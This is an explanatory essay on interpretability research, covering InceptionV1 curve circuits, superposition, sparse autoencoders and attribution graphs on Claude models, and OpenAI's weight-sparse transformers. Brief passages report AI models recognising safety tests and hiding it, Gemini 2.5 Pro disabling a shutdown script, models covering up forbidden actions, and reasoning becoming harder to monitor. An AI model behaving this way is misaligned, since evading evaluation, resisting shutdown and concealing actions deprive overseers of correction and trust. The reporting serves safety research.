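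Knowing that a neuron detects curves also isn't enough to predict exactly how strongly it will fire. The best of the drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, but a barely visible change in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The researchers expected to study the ten neurons in a week, but it took them months. They said they understood the basics at first glance and spent the rest of the time on details and new techniques. At that rate, no team could finish even this network by hand. A team could glance at each neuron, but that would provide much weaker evidence.

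### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the curve detectors back to the pixels. The first layer finds edges. The next layers combine edges into short lines, then into longer lines and small curves, and finally into the curves of layer 3b. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons that match the shape it detects, and negative weights from those that detect curves facing the opposite way.

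The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, which a person could read in 14 hours. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one design. Many of the neurons that feed into them are also roughly rotated copies of each other, and the weights connecting them to the detectors rotate to match. Someone who understands one copy understands the others, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

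One of the researchers then chose weights for a new set of curve detectors without looking at the values in the original. The new neurons fired in roughly the same pattern as the trained ones across drawn curves of many sizes and angles. They could not handle colours and textures as the trained ones do, so the explanation covers how the network finds the shape of a curve but leaves out some of what makes it work on photographs.

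This is still one of the best results from reading weights. The artificial neurons corresponded one-to-one with the trained ones. ARC also built a network by hand to imitate a trained one, but could not match most of the trained neurons to its design.

Curves may have been a lucky choice, since people expected an image network to detect them. But the group also found neurons it had not expected, such as some that compare fine texture with a smooth area. These seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Another circuit detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, it processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. A simpler design would have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

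Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image networks: AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. If different networks generally learn the same features, a person who has understood one will find the next easier to understand. But the researchers called their evidence that networks generally share features anecdotal.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The method worked less well in the later layers, where some neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared a subtle feature and decided they did not, because the neuron's feature visualisations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal.

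*Zoom In* also explains why such neurons make weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a reader can't consider them separately.

A second example seemed to show how polysemantic neurons arise. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that its output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron as they had expected. They suggested that the network was saving neurons by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and called this superposition.

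The combination would be useful only if a later neuron could use it to detect the car. Suppose a car gives three dog neurons activations of 0.5 each, and a dog gives one of them an activation of 1. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts 1.2 gets 0.3 for the car and −0.2 for the dog, so after ReLU it fires only for the car. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

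Superposition became the standard explanation for why later layers were so hard to read. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron wherever they fit, the features in a neuron follow no pattern a reader could learn. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and trained additional networks to separate the features.

### The same neurons, read again

Nick Cammarata, who helped write all four of these articles, now works at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and his colleagues had misread both examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

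According to the new account, 4e:55 detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026) describes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. They changed the feature visualisation to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and looked at what inhibits the neuron most. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the V of water from a fireboat and the fronts of cars excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

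On this view, the older images contained whiskers because ImageNet has many pictures of cats and dogs. A program that adjusts pixels to activate a neuron therefore tends to add fur and whiskers, whether or not the neuron depends on them.

The new account contradicts an older argument for treating 4e:55 as polysemantic. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on LessWrong, considers whether such a neuron might detect "sleekness", in which case it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers who ran experiments like this found that only cats and cars activated the neuron, but the new account includes foxes and jets of flame. The search for a shared property could also fail because nobody thought of the right one, and a shape is a much more obvious candidate for an image network than sleekness. However, a V explains pointed faces better than it explains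 the cat legs in the original description.

Cammarata now thinks the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. He reports that his team used AI agents to trace signals through this circuit and to cut parts of it. The car signal passes through these pose neurons to the circuits that classify cars and also to those that classify dogs. Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination in the way superposition requires. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

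The weights in this circuit had not changed since 2020, and the researchers had recorded them correctly, but one of their labels was wrong. A large positive weight from "car" to "dog" looks arbitrary, but it seems sensible if the second label is "facing the camera" instead.

### Was the old design to blame?

Relabelling two examples doesn't explain why the last layer of InceptionV1 looked so chaotic. Researchers at the time could interpret almost none of its neurons, about 5% by 高's estimate. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). He argues that the later layers in the old design did not learn properly, and that designers have since fixed this for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

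To test this, he trained a network with the newer improvements on the same images, without making it larger. He found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. ConvNeXt, a more recent design for image networks, is cited as an example of the modern architectures that give this result. Cammarata calls the retrained network the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

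Both the tools and the architecture had changed since 2020, so the jump from about 5% to 99% can't be attributed to either alone. New tools also made the original network easier to read. But when Cammarata retrained the old design, its later layers were still messy, which suggests the architecture matters.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. He reports that they learned coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This is probably the strongest evidence in the image half of the essay, because the two explanations predict different results, though it still depends on someone's judgement of which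 things are unrelated.

### Neurons that grow branches

Some neurons respond to a strange assortment of things, even when researchers examine them with better tools. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to something similar, and then to things similar to that.

One neuron in high's account at first detected yellow rapeseed flowers. It later responded to other yellow things and, separately, to other round things. Its response to fields of flowers extended to dogs standing in such fields, and eventually it responded to green broccoli too. Someone who examined only the finished neuron would see that it responds to flowers and broccoli, and might conclude that the network had combined them at random. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that at first responded only to "iy", then also to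 "diy", and through that to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Superposition would combine two things in one neuron merely because they seldom appear together, whereas in recursive generalization each new thing resembles something the neuron already detects. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. He found that they had generalized too far, but to things similar to those they already detected.

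A person can connect almost any two things with a long enough chain of associations. Cats and cars, for instance, could be linked through eyes and headlights, or through pointed faces and pointed bonnets. An explanation of this kind is therefore weak evidence if it is based only on the trained neuron. Watching the neuron during training gives much better evidence, because the intermediate steps in the explanation have to appear in the right order.

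*PURE* (2024) suggests also checking which circuits activate a neuron. It describes an image neuron that responds to both mazes and hairy dogs, and splits it into two "virtual" neurons according to the circuits that activate it. If separate circuits detect the mazes and the dogs, a single phrase that a person might use to cover both, such as "dense winding lines", doesn't describe how the neuron works.

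Even when all of a neuron's branches make sense, its weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose the rapeseed neuron has a large positive weight to some later neuron. That weight might be there because of yellow, roundness, dogs in fields or broccoli, and the reader has to find out which. The 25 connections in *Zoom In* are still a problem, although related meanings should be easier to sort out than arbitrary ones.

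### How much has been shown

According to 高, the 99% to 100% figure counts neurons for which the team could find a fairly clear explanation. This is a much less strict test than the one the curve detectors passed. Cammarata warns that any single score for how "clean" a network is should be treated as rough, since it depends on where one sets the thresholds. He has put the retrained network online, so anyone can look through its neurons and disagree. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions predict when neurons fire, but in language models.

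The published criticism is mostly about the essay's wider claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes two of the sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

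Neither objection includes a new test of the image results. Hilton's estimate concerns models far larger than InceptionV1 and could be correct even if Cammarata is right about every neuron in his retrained network. Potts's complaint applies more to the essay's broad conclusions than to its experiments. Training networks of many sizes and examining their neurons produces evidence, not just a hunch, and another team could repeat the work.

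Even in the early layers of InceptionV1, which are generally considered the most readable, inspecting neurons one at a time misses some features. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found more curve detectors, at angles the known ones did not cover, that did not show up in any single neuron. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. So some of what the network represents lies in directions that run across several neurons.

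That need not mean superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a neuron can respond to several things for other reasons. The rotated toy model of *cat*, *ocelot* and *table*, for example, has two features and two numbers per word. Each feature could have its own number, but each number mixes both features. Cammarata could therefore be right that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, even if some of its features only become readable along a different set of axes.

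## Claude 3 Sonnet: finding features with sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who moved on to language models still assumed superposition, so they looked for the directions in which a model stores its features. In 2024 Anthropic trained a second network to find these directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was already selling.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features: red, green and blue. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give each colour an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

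red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the active features. To read a feature back, we multiply each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and add up the results. Doing this with two arrows gives 1 if they are the same and −1/2 if they are different.

| Active features | Activations | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads |
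|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is active, ReLU turns both −0.5 readings into 0 and leaves the correct reading for red. When red and green are both fully active, each reads as half its true value, but a reader can still tell which two are active. If green is less than half as strong as red, its reading falls below zero and ReLU sets it to 0. When all three are fully active, the arrows cancel, so white gives the same readings as black.

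The scheme therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each colour is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one colour is active, at least one other is active too only about 2% of the time. That figure rises to 75% if each colour is active half the time.

Recovering features that share a neuron depends on ReLU as much as on rarity. A single neuron can store two features if one pushes its value up and the other pushes it down. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that as the two features become rarer, a calculation that uses ReLU can recover almost all of the variation in both, while one limited to multiplying and adding always misses at least half of it.

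### How many neurons are enough

With *n* features and *d* neurons, the largest overlap between two arrows is at least

√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))).

For three features and two neurons this is 1/2, so no arrangement does better than spacing the features 120 degrees apart. As *n* grows, the limit levels off at 1/√*d*, so in a layer of 10,000 neurons it never exceeds 0.01, however many features there are.

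Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose 100 other features are active in that layer, and each changes the reading of red by 0.01, up or down. If all the changes have the same sign, they total 1, as much as red would contribute. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, which adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can remove.

These two cases lead to very different limits. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with the best-spaced arrows, a reader can identify every possible combination of active features if fewer than roughly √*d* are active. If features switch on at random and rare failures are acceptable, the limit rises to roughly *d*/log *n*. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, the limits are 100 and about 700 active features, ignoring constant factors. Storing features is also easier than using them. Shi and colleagues describe families of simple logical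 tasks for which a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than to store them.

The mathematics proves that a network could store far more features than it has neurons, but not that trained language models do so, which Cammarata disputes. It also starts from a given set of arrows, and nobody knows a trained model's arrows in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to guess the arrows. It takes a list of activations *x* from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder decides how active each entry is:

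*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the entries' arrows *d*ᵢ and a constant *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over a large amount of text,

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many entries are active, and λ sets by how much. The penalty includes the length of each arrow because otherwise training could halve every *f* and double every arrow, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. This is the same rescaling that makes the weights of a ReLU neuron ambiguous.

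The formula doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations, so the autoencoder can learn entries for features that the layer doesn't store. When red and green are both active, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from two entries at a penalty of 2λ. A yellow entry pointing in exactly that direction would reduce the penalty to λ. If red and green are often active together and the dictionary has enough room, training will tend to add yellow, even though the layer stores only red, green and blue.

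### Thirty-four million entries

Anthropic had already used this method on a one-layer transformer, but many researchers doubted that it would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024; reissued by Anthropic as a preprint in 2026), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to activations from the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The team trained dictionaries of three sizes, and many entries in the larger ones never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

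| Entries in the dictionary | Never active | Left in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. A person reading one label per second would need more than four months for the 12 million entries, but less than five minutes for those active on such a token. If the labels are right, a dictionary can serve as an index, which the counting argument does not account for.

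Templeton and colleagues chose four features with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and checked their labels. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the labels very well. Weak activations were often on text about related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks.

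Four hand-picked features are weak evidence about millions of others, so the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron in the earlier layers, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those neurons.

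These tests mostly checked whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. They did check that the bridge feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of several language versions of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. But someone who wanted to use a feature to detect a concept would need to know how often it fails to fire when the concept is present.

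One feature shows how much testing a label can need. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which suggested that it detected typing errors. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence. The researchers then found that it fired on division by zero and other faults in code, so they labeled it "code error".

### Turning features up and down

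Templeton and colleagues also tested their labels by steering, which means fixing a feature at an artificial value while the model runs.

| Feature | Setting | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | Said that it was the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times its maximum | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times its maximum | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
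| Addition | 5 times its maximum | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |

In the last case, Sonnet also explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. The researchers labeled the features by looking at text that activated them, then steered on text that did not, so the steering tested whether the labels predicted the features' effects. But results at values this far above the normal range are weaker evidence of what the features do in ordinary use.

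Switching off a feature that is already active is a more natural test. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels", and looked for the features that made "sad" more likely than "happy". The two with the largest effect represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Listing the most active features was less helpful, since one of them responded to the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

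Removing features one by one is slow, so the researchers usually estimated the effect of removal, calling the estimate the feature's attribution. They multiplied the feature's activation by the amount each unit of activation should widen the gap between the scores for the two words. A feature with an activation of 3 that widens the gap by 0.2 per unit has an attribution of 0.6. In the examples they checked in full, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of removal.

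### What the dictionaries left out

The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, but some of what they missed clearly mattered. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. A dictionary with *N* entries in use had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in *N* words of text. On that trend, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion entries in use. But a model can also identify something by combining broader features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City.

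Larger dictionaries also divided the same subjects differently. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It is hard to say which of these sets of features the model uses, and the yellow entry in the colour example suggests there may be no good answer. Larger dictionaries might contain finer concepts that Sonnet uses, or just separate entries for common combinations.

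Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders whose arrows could barely move from their random starting positions during training. These autoencoders scored close to normal ones on several standard tests, so scores on those tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Steering or removing a feature provides better evidence, because it tests how the feature affects the model's output.

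### Linking features into circuits

A dictionary for one layer shows which features are active there, but not how the model computed them. To trace the computation, researchers used transcoders. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it is given, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and learns to produce the block's output, using a few dictionary entries at a time. When transcoders replace the original blocks, a person can follow a calculation from one labelled feature to the next.

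In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on this approach. The index of its research, Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the first, *Circuit Tracing*, as a way to follow the "step-by-step" computation behind a response to a single prompt. The second, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The researchers built what they call an attribution graph in four steps:

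1. They trained transcoders to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. Each feature could contribute to the output of several later layers.
2. They ran a prompt and recorded which features were active. They added a correction for everything the transcoders got wrong, so that the substitute gave the same output as Haiku on that prompt.
3. They held attention fixed at the values it had in that run. The direct effect of one feature on another was then just the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
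4. They drew an arrow for each effect, deleted the weak ones and grouped similar features together.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in Haiku itself with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

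The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successful cases, and even there the graphs capture only part of what the model does. One reason is that the method holds attention fixed, so the graphs cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post about the much smaller model GPT-2, tries to fill this gap by training separate transcoders for attention. The transcoders that reproduce where the model attends use about 10 to 20 features per token.

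### Reading a substitute

Nobody read Claude's weights in any of this work. The arrows in the dictionary are also weights, but they belong to the autoencoder. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If it were 4,000 numbers wide, the encoder and decoder of the largest dictionary would have about 270 billion weights in total, more than many language models have. People can still use the dictionary because they read each entry's label and the text that activates it instead of the autoencoder's weights.

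The labels help people interpret the model's activations, but they don't make its weights any easier to understand. If two models had different weights but the same activations in the middle layer, the same dictionary would fit both. A transcoder comes closer to explaining the weights, because it imitates a calculation that particular weights carry out. But it has its own weights and can get the same result by a different method. The networks that learned modular addition showed how easily this can mislead people, since two different methods of adding produced nearly the same scores.

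The Sacramento experiment reduces this worry for the Texas features because it changed the original model. It does not confirm every arrow in the graph. A good reconstruction score can't either, so Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where someone intervened on it and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

A newer tool from Anthropic replaces the dictionary with descriptions in ordinary words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write these descriptions of activations and another to reconstruct the activations from them. The tool helped Anthropic check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to corroborate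 such findings with other methods, because training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true.

### DeepMind's practical tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, so he had not always doubted the project.

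Probes are simple classifiers that detect something from a model's activations. Contrary to the team's expectation, probes that used a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder mostly handled unfamiliar data no better than probes that used the raw activations. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

They also thought they had been measuring the wrong thing. Much of their research had tried to lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team now recommends choosing a practical task early and trying the simplest methods first.

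Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple one.

In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team found the cause without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

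These results show that a dictionary of millions of features is seldom the best tool for someone who already knows what to look for, because collecting examples of that one thing is easier. They don't show that the features in Sonnet were mislabelled. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

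The team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach", though it does not rule out success with more time. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, described the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead".

### The case for ambition

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, argues that someone with a full account of a model's mechanisms could predict its behaviour in new situations and change its goals safely. A collection of useful tricks cannot offer this. For example, subtracting one direction from Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour on existing tests, but gave no guarantee about situations nobody had thought of.

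Critics also worry about which research a practical test favors. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort, and researchers who do it must compete with methods that avoid that effort. The work that continues is then whatever performs best in the comparison, even if it explains very little. The post also complains that natural language autoencoders can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace their descriptions back to particular parts of the activations.

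One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that anyone can foresee the use of a great discovery, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected science might produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

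Practical tests of sparse autoencoders revealed a weakness that researchers might have missed for years while reconstruction scores improved. But a test of one tool can't settle whether networks are understandable, particularly if the tool was designed for the wrong problem. Cammarata thinks sparse autoencoders were, and that researchers could have studied the original networks directly.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

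Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms in a network by breaking it into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some work on sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

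One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning, complicates the argument for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people will have to inspect activations more often, even for problems they could once have solved by reading the model's output.

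Lindsey also points to investigations of real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A few well-tested features, or a direction found with a simple probe, may be enough to tell them. The reasons Lindsey puts first are about how urgently people need such answers, whereas Nanda's team also doubts that anyone can reverse-engineer a large model almost completely.

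## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

A sparse autoencoder helps people interpret a model's activations without changing its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to make the weights themselves readable. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

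### Large weights that do almost nothing

A large weight in a dense model can be there by accident. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with a list of 256 numbers, so the tokens have to share directions. The researchers multiplied the matrices on either side of that list to get one number for the direct effect of each token on each possible next token. For the token "IN", the largest of these numbers is for "utions" as the next token.

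"Utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model override it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most important connections from "IN". But someone who started with the largest weights would look at it first and might spend a long time trying to explain it.

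Large weights sometimes reflect meaningful connections. For example, the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters. But a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether a connection is meaningful or is like the one from "IN" to "utions". Weights of the second kind are called interference weights. Gao argues in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to be sure of avoiding them.

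### How training produces the zeros

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2. After each update, the training program keeps a fixed share of the weights in every matrix, choosing the largest regardless of sign, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the matrix becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The next update still applies to all four, so a weight that was set to zero can return if it becomes one of the two largest.

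Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only the largest quarter of activations to be nonzero at many points in the network.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which are individual coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels takes many connections, and the model has few. Training therefore pushes the model away from distributed representations and towards one concept per channel.

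Gao and colleagues added one dense part to the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, or about 4.2 million numbers. The table adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. It is readable despite its size because it is a learned version of a bigram table. Without it, the model would have to use its scarce connections to represent which token tends to follow which.

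### Finding the part that does a task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read one by one. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task.

The researchers divided the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Their pruning program gives every node a switch and learns which to turn off by minimising the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on. Turning a node off fixes its activation at its average over ordinary code, a method called mean ablation. The program looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

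The nodes that remain, and the nonzero weights between them, form the circuit. Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted ordinary code equally well. As a further check, Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, which badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

These are averages over all 20 tasks, and the average circuit had hundreds or thousands of connections, depending on the model. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day, including removing nodes the program had failed to prune.

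### Closing a quotation mark, weight by weight

Text in Python goes between single or double quotation marks, and the opening and closing marks must match. The model should therefore close `print("hello` with a double mark and `print('hello` with a single one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

It uses one attention head. For each token, the head computes a key, which helps determine how much attention that token gets, and a value, which is what the head copies from it. The head also computes a query for the current token. It multiplies the query by each key, uses softmax to turn the results into shares, and averages the values, weighted by those shares.

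The connections below are those in the trained model, but the weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Gao and colleagues show actual values between −0.23 and 0.18 for the first six connections.

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for an opening double mark | Double-mark neuron | 1 |
| Channel for an opening single mark | Single-mark neuron | 1 |
| Double-mark neuron | "Any mark" channel | 1 |
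| Single-mark neuron | "Any mark" channel | 1 |
| Double-mark neuron | "Which mark" channel | 1 |
| Single-mark neuron | "Which mark" channel | −1 |
| "Any mark" channel | Key | 1.5 |
| "Which mark" channel | Value | 1 |
| Value | Output channel | 1 |

Suppose the text so far is `print("hello world`, split into the tokens `print`, `("`, `hello` and `world`. At the second token, the channel for an opening double quotation mark is 1, so the double-mark neuron outputs 1. The "any mark" and "which mark" channels both become 1, the key is 1.5 and the value is 1. At the other three tokens, all of these are 0.

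The query in this circuit is a constant, say 4. Multiplying it by the keys gives 6 for the quotation mark and 0 for each of the other tokens. Softmax then gives the mark 99% of the attention, so the output channel receives about 0.99. A positive output raises the score for a closing double mark. If the text had opened with a single mark, the "which mark" channel would have been −1, the output would have been −0.99, and the model would have closed with a single mark.

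The distance to the opening mark makes little difference. With 100 other tokens in between, the mark would still get 80% of the attention, and the sign of the output would be the same.

In a forum post announcing the paper, Gao wrote that many of the circuits are simple enough to draw completely "on a whiteboard", and this one clearly is. Readers can also easily check that the key finds the mark regardless of its type, while the value carries the type. People can read these weights because they know what each end of every connection represents, as they did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

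Even a complete drawing of the circuit leaves out some of what its parts do. The two neurons, the value channel and the channel for queries and keys have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning throughout ordinary Python code. Gao and colleagues also tested their claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value for all of the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. So the query varies a little in ways that matter elsewhere, but treating it as constant is a good simplification.

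### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, one attention head in the model they studied takes a signal that is on for opening brackets and averages it over all the tokens so far. A second head then computes whether the average is above a threshold.

This is a poor way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside a list has 2 opening brackets, so if the text is 10 tokens long the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. A simple list of the same length has an average of 0.1 and gets one bracket. But once a nested list reaches 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, and the model should wrongly treat it as a simple list. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. (These numbers are also invented.)

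The full model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models count brackets in a similar way.

This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict errors they had not seen, then confirmed them in a model with nothing removed. The explanation still leaves out a lot. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and to simplify the explanation, the researchers omitted another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. They thought this circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

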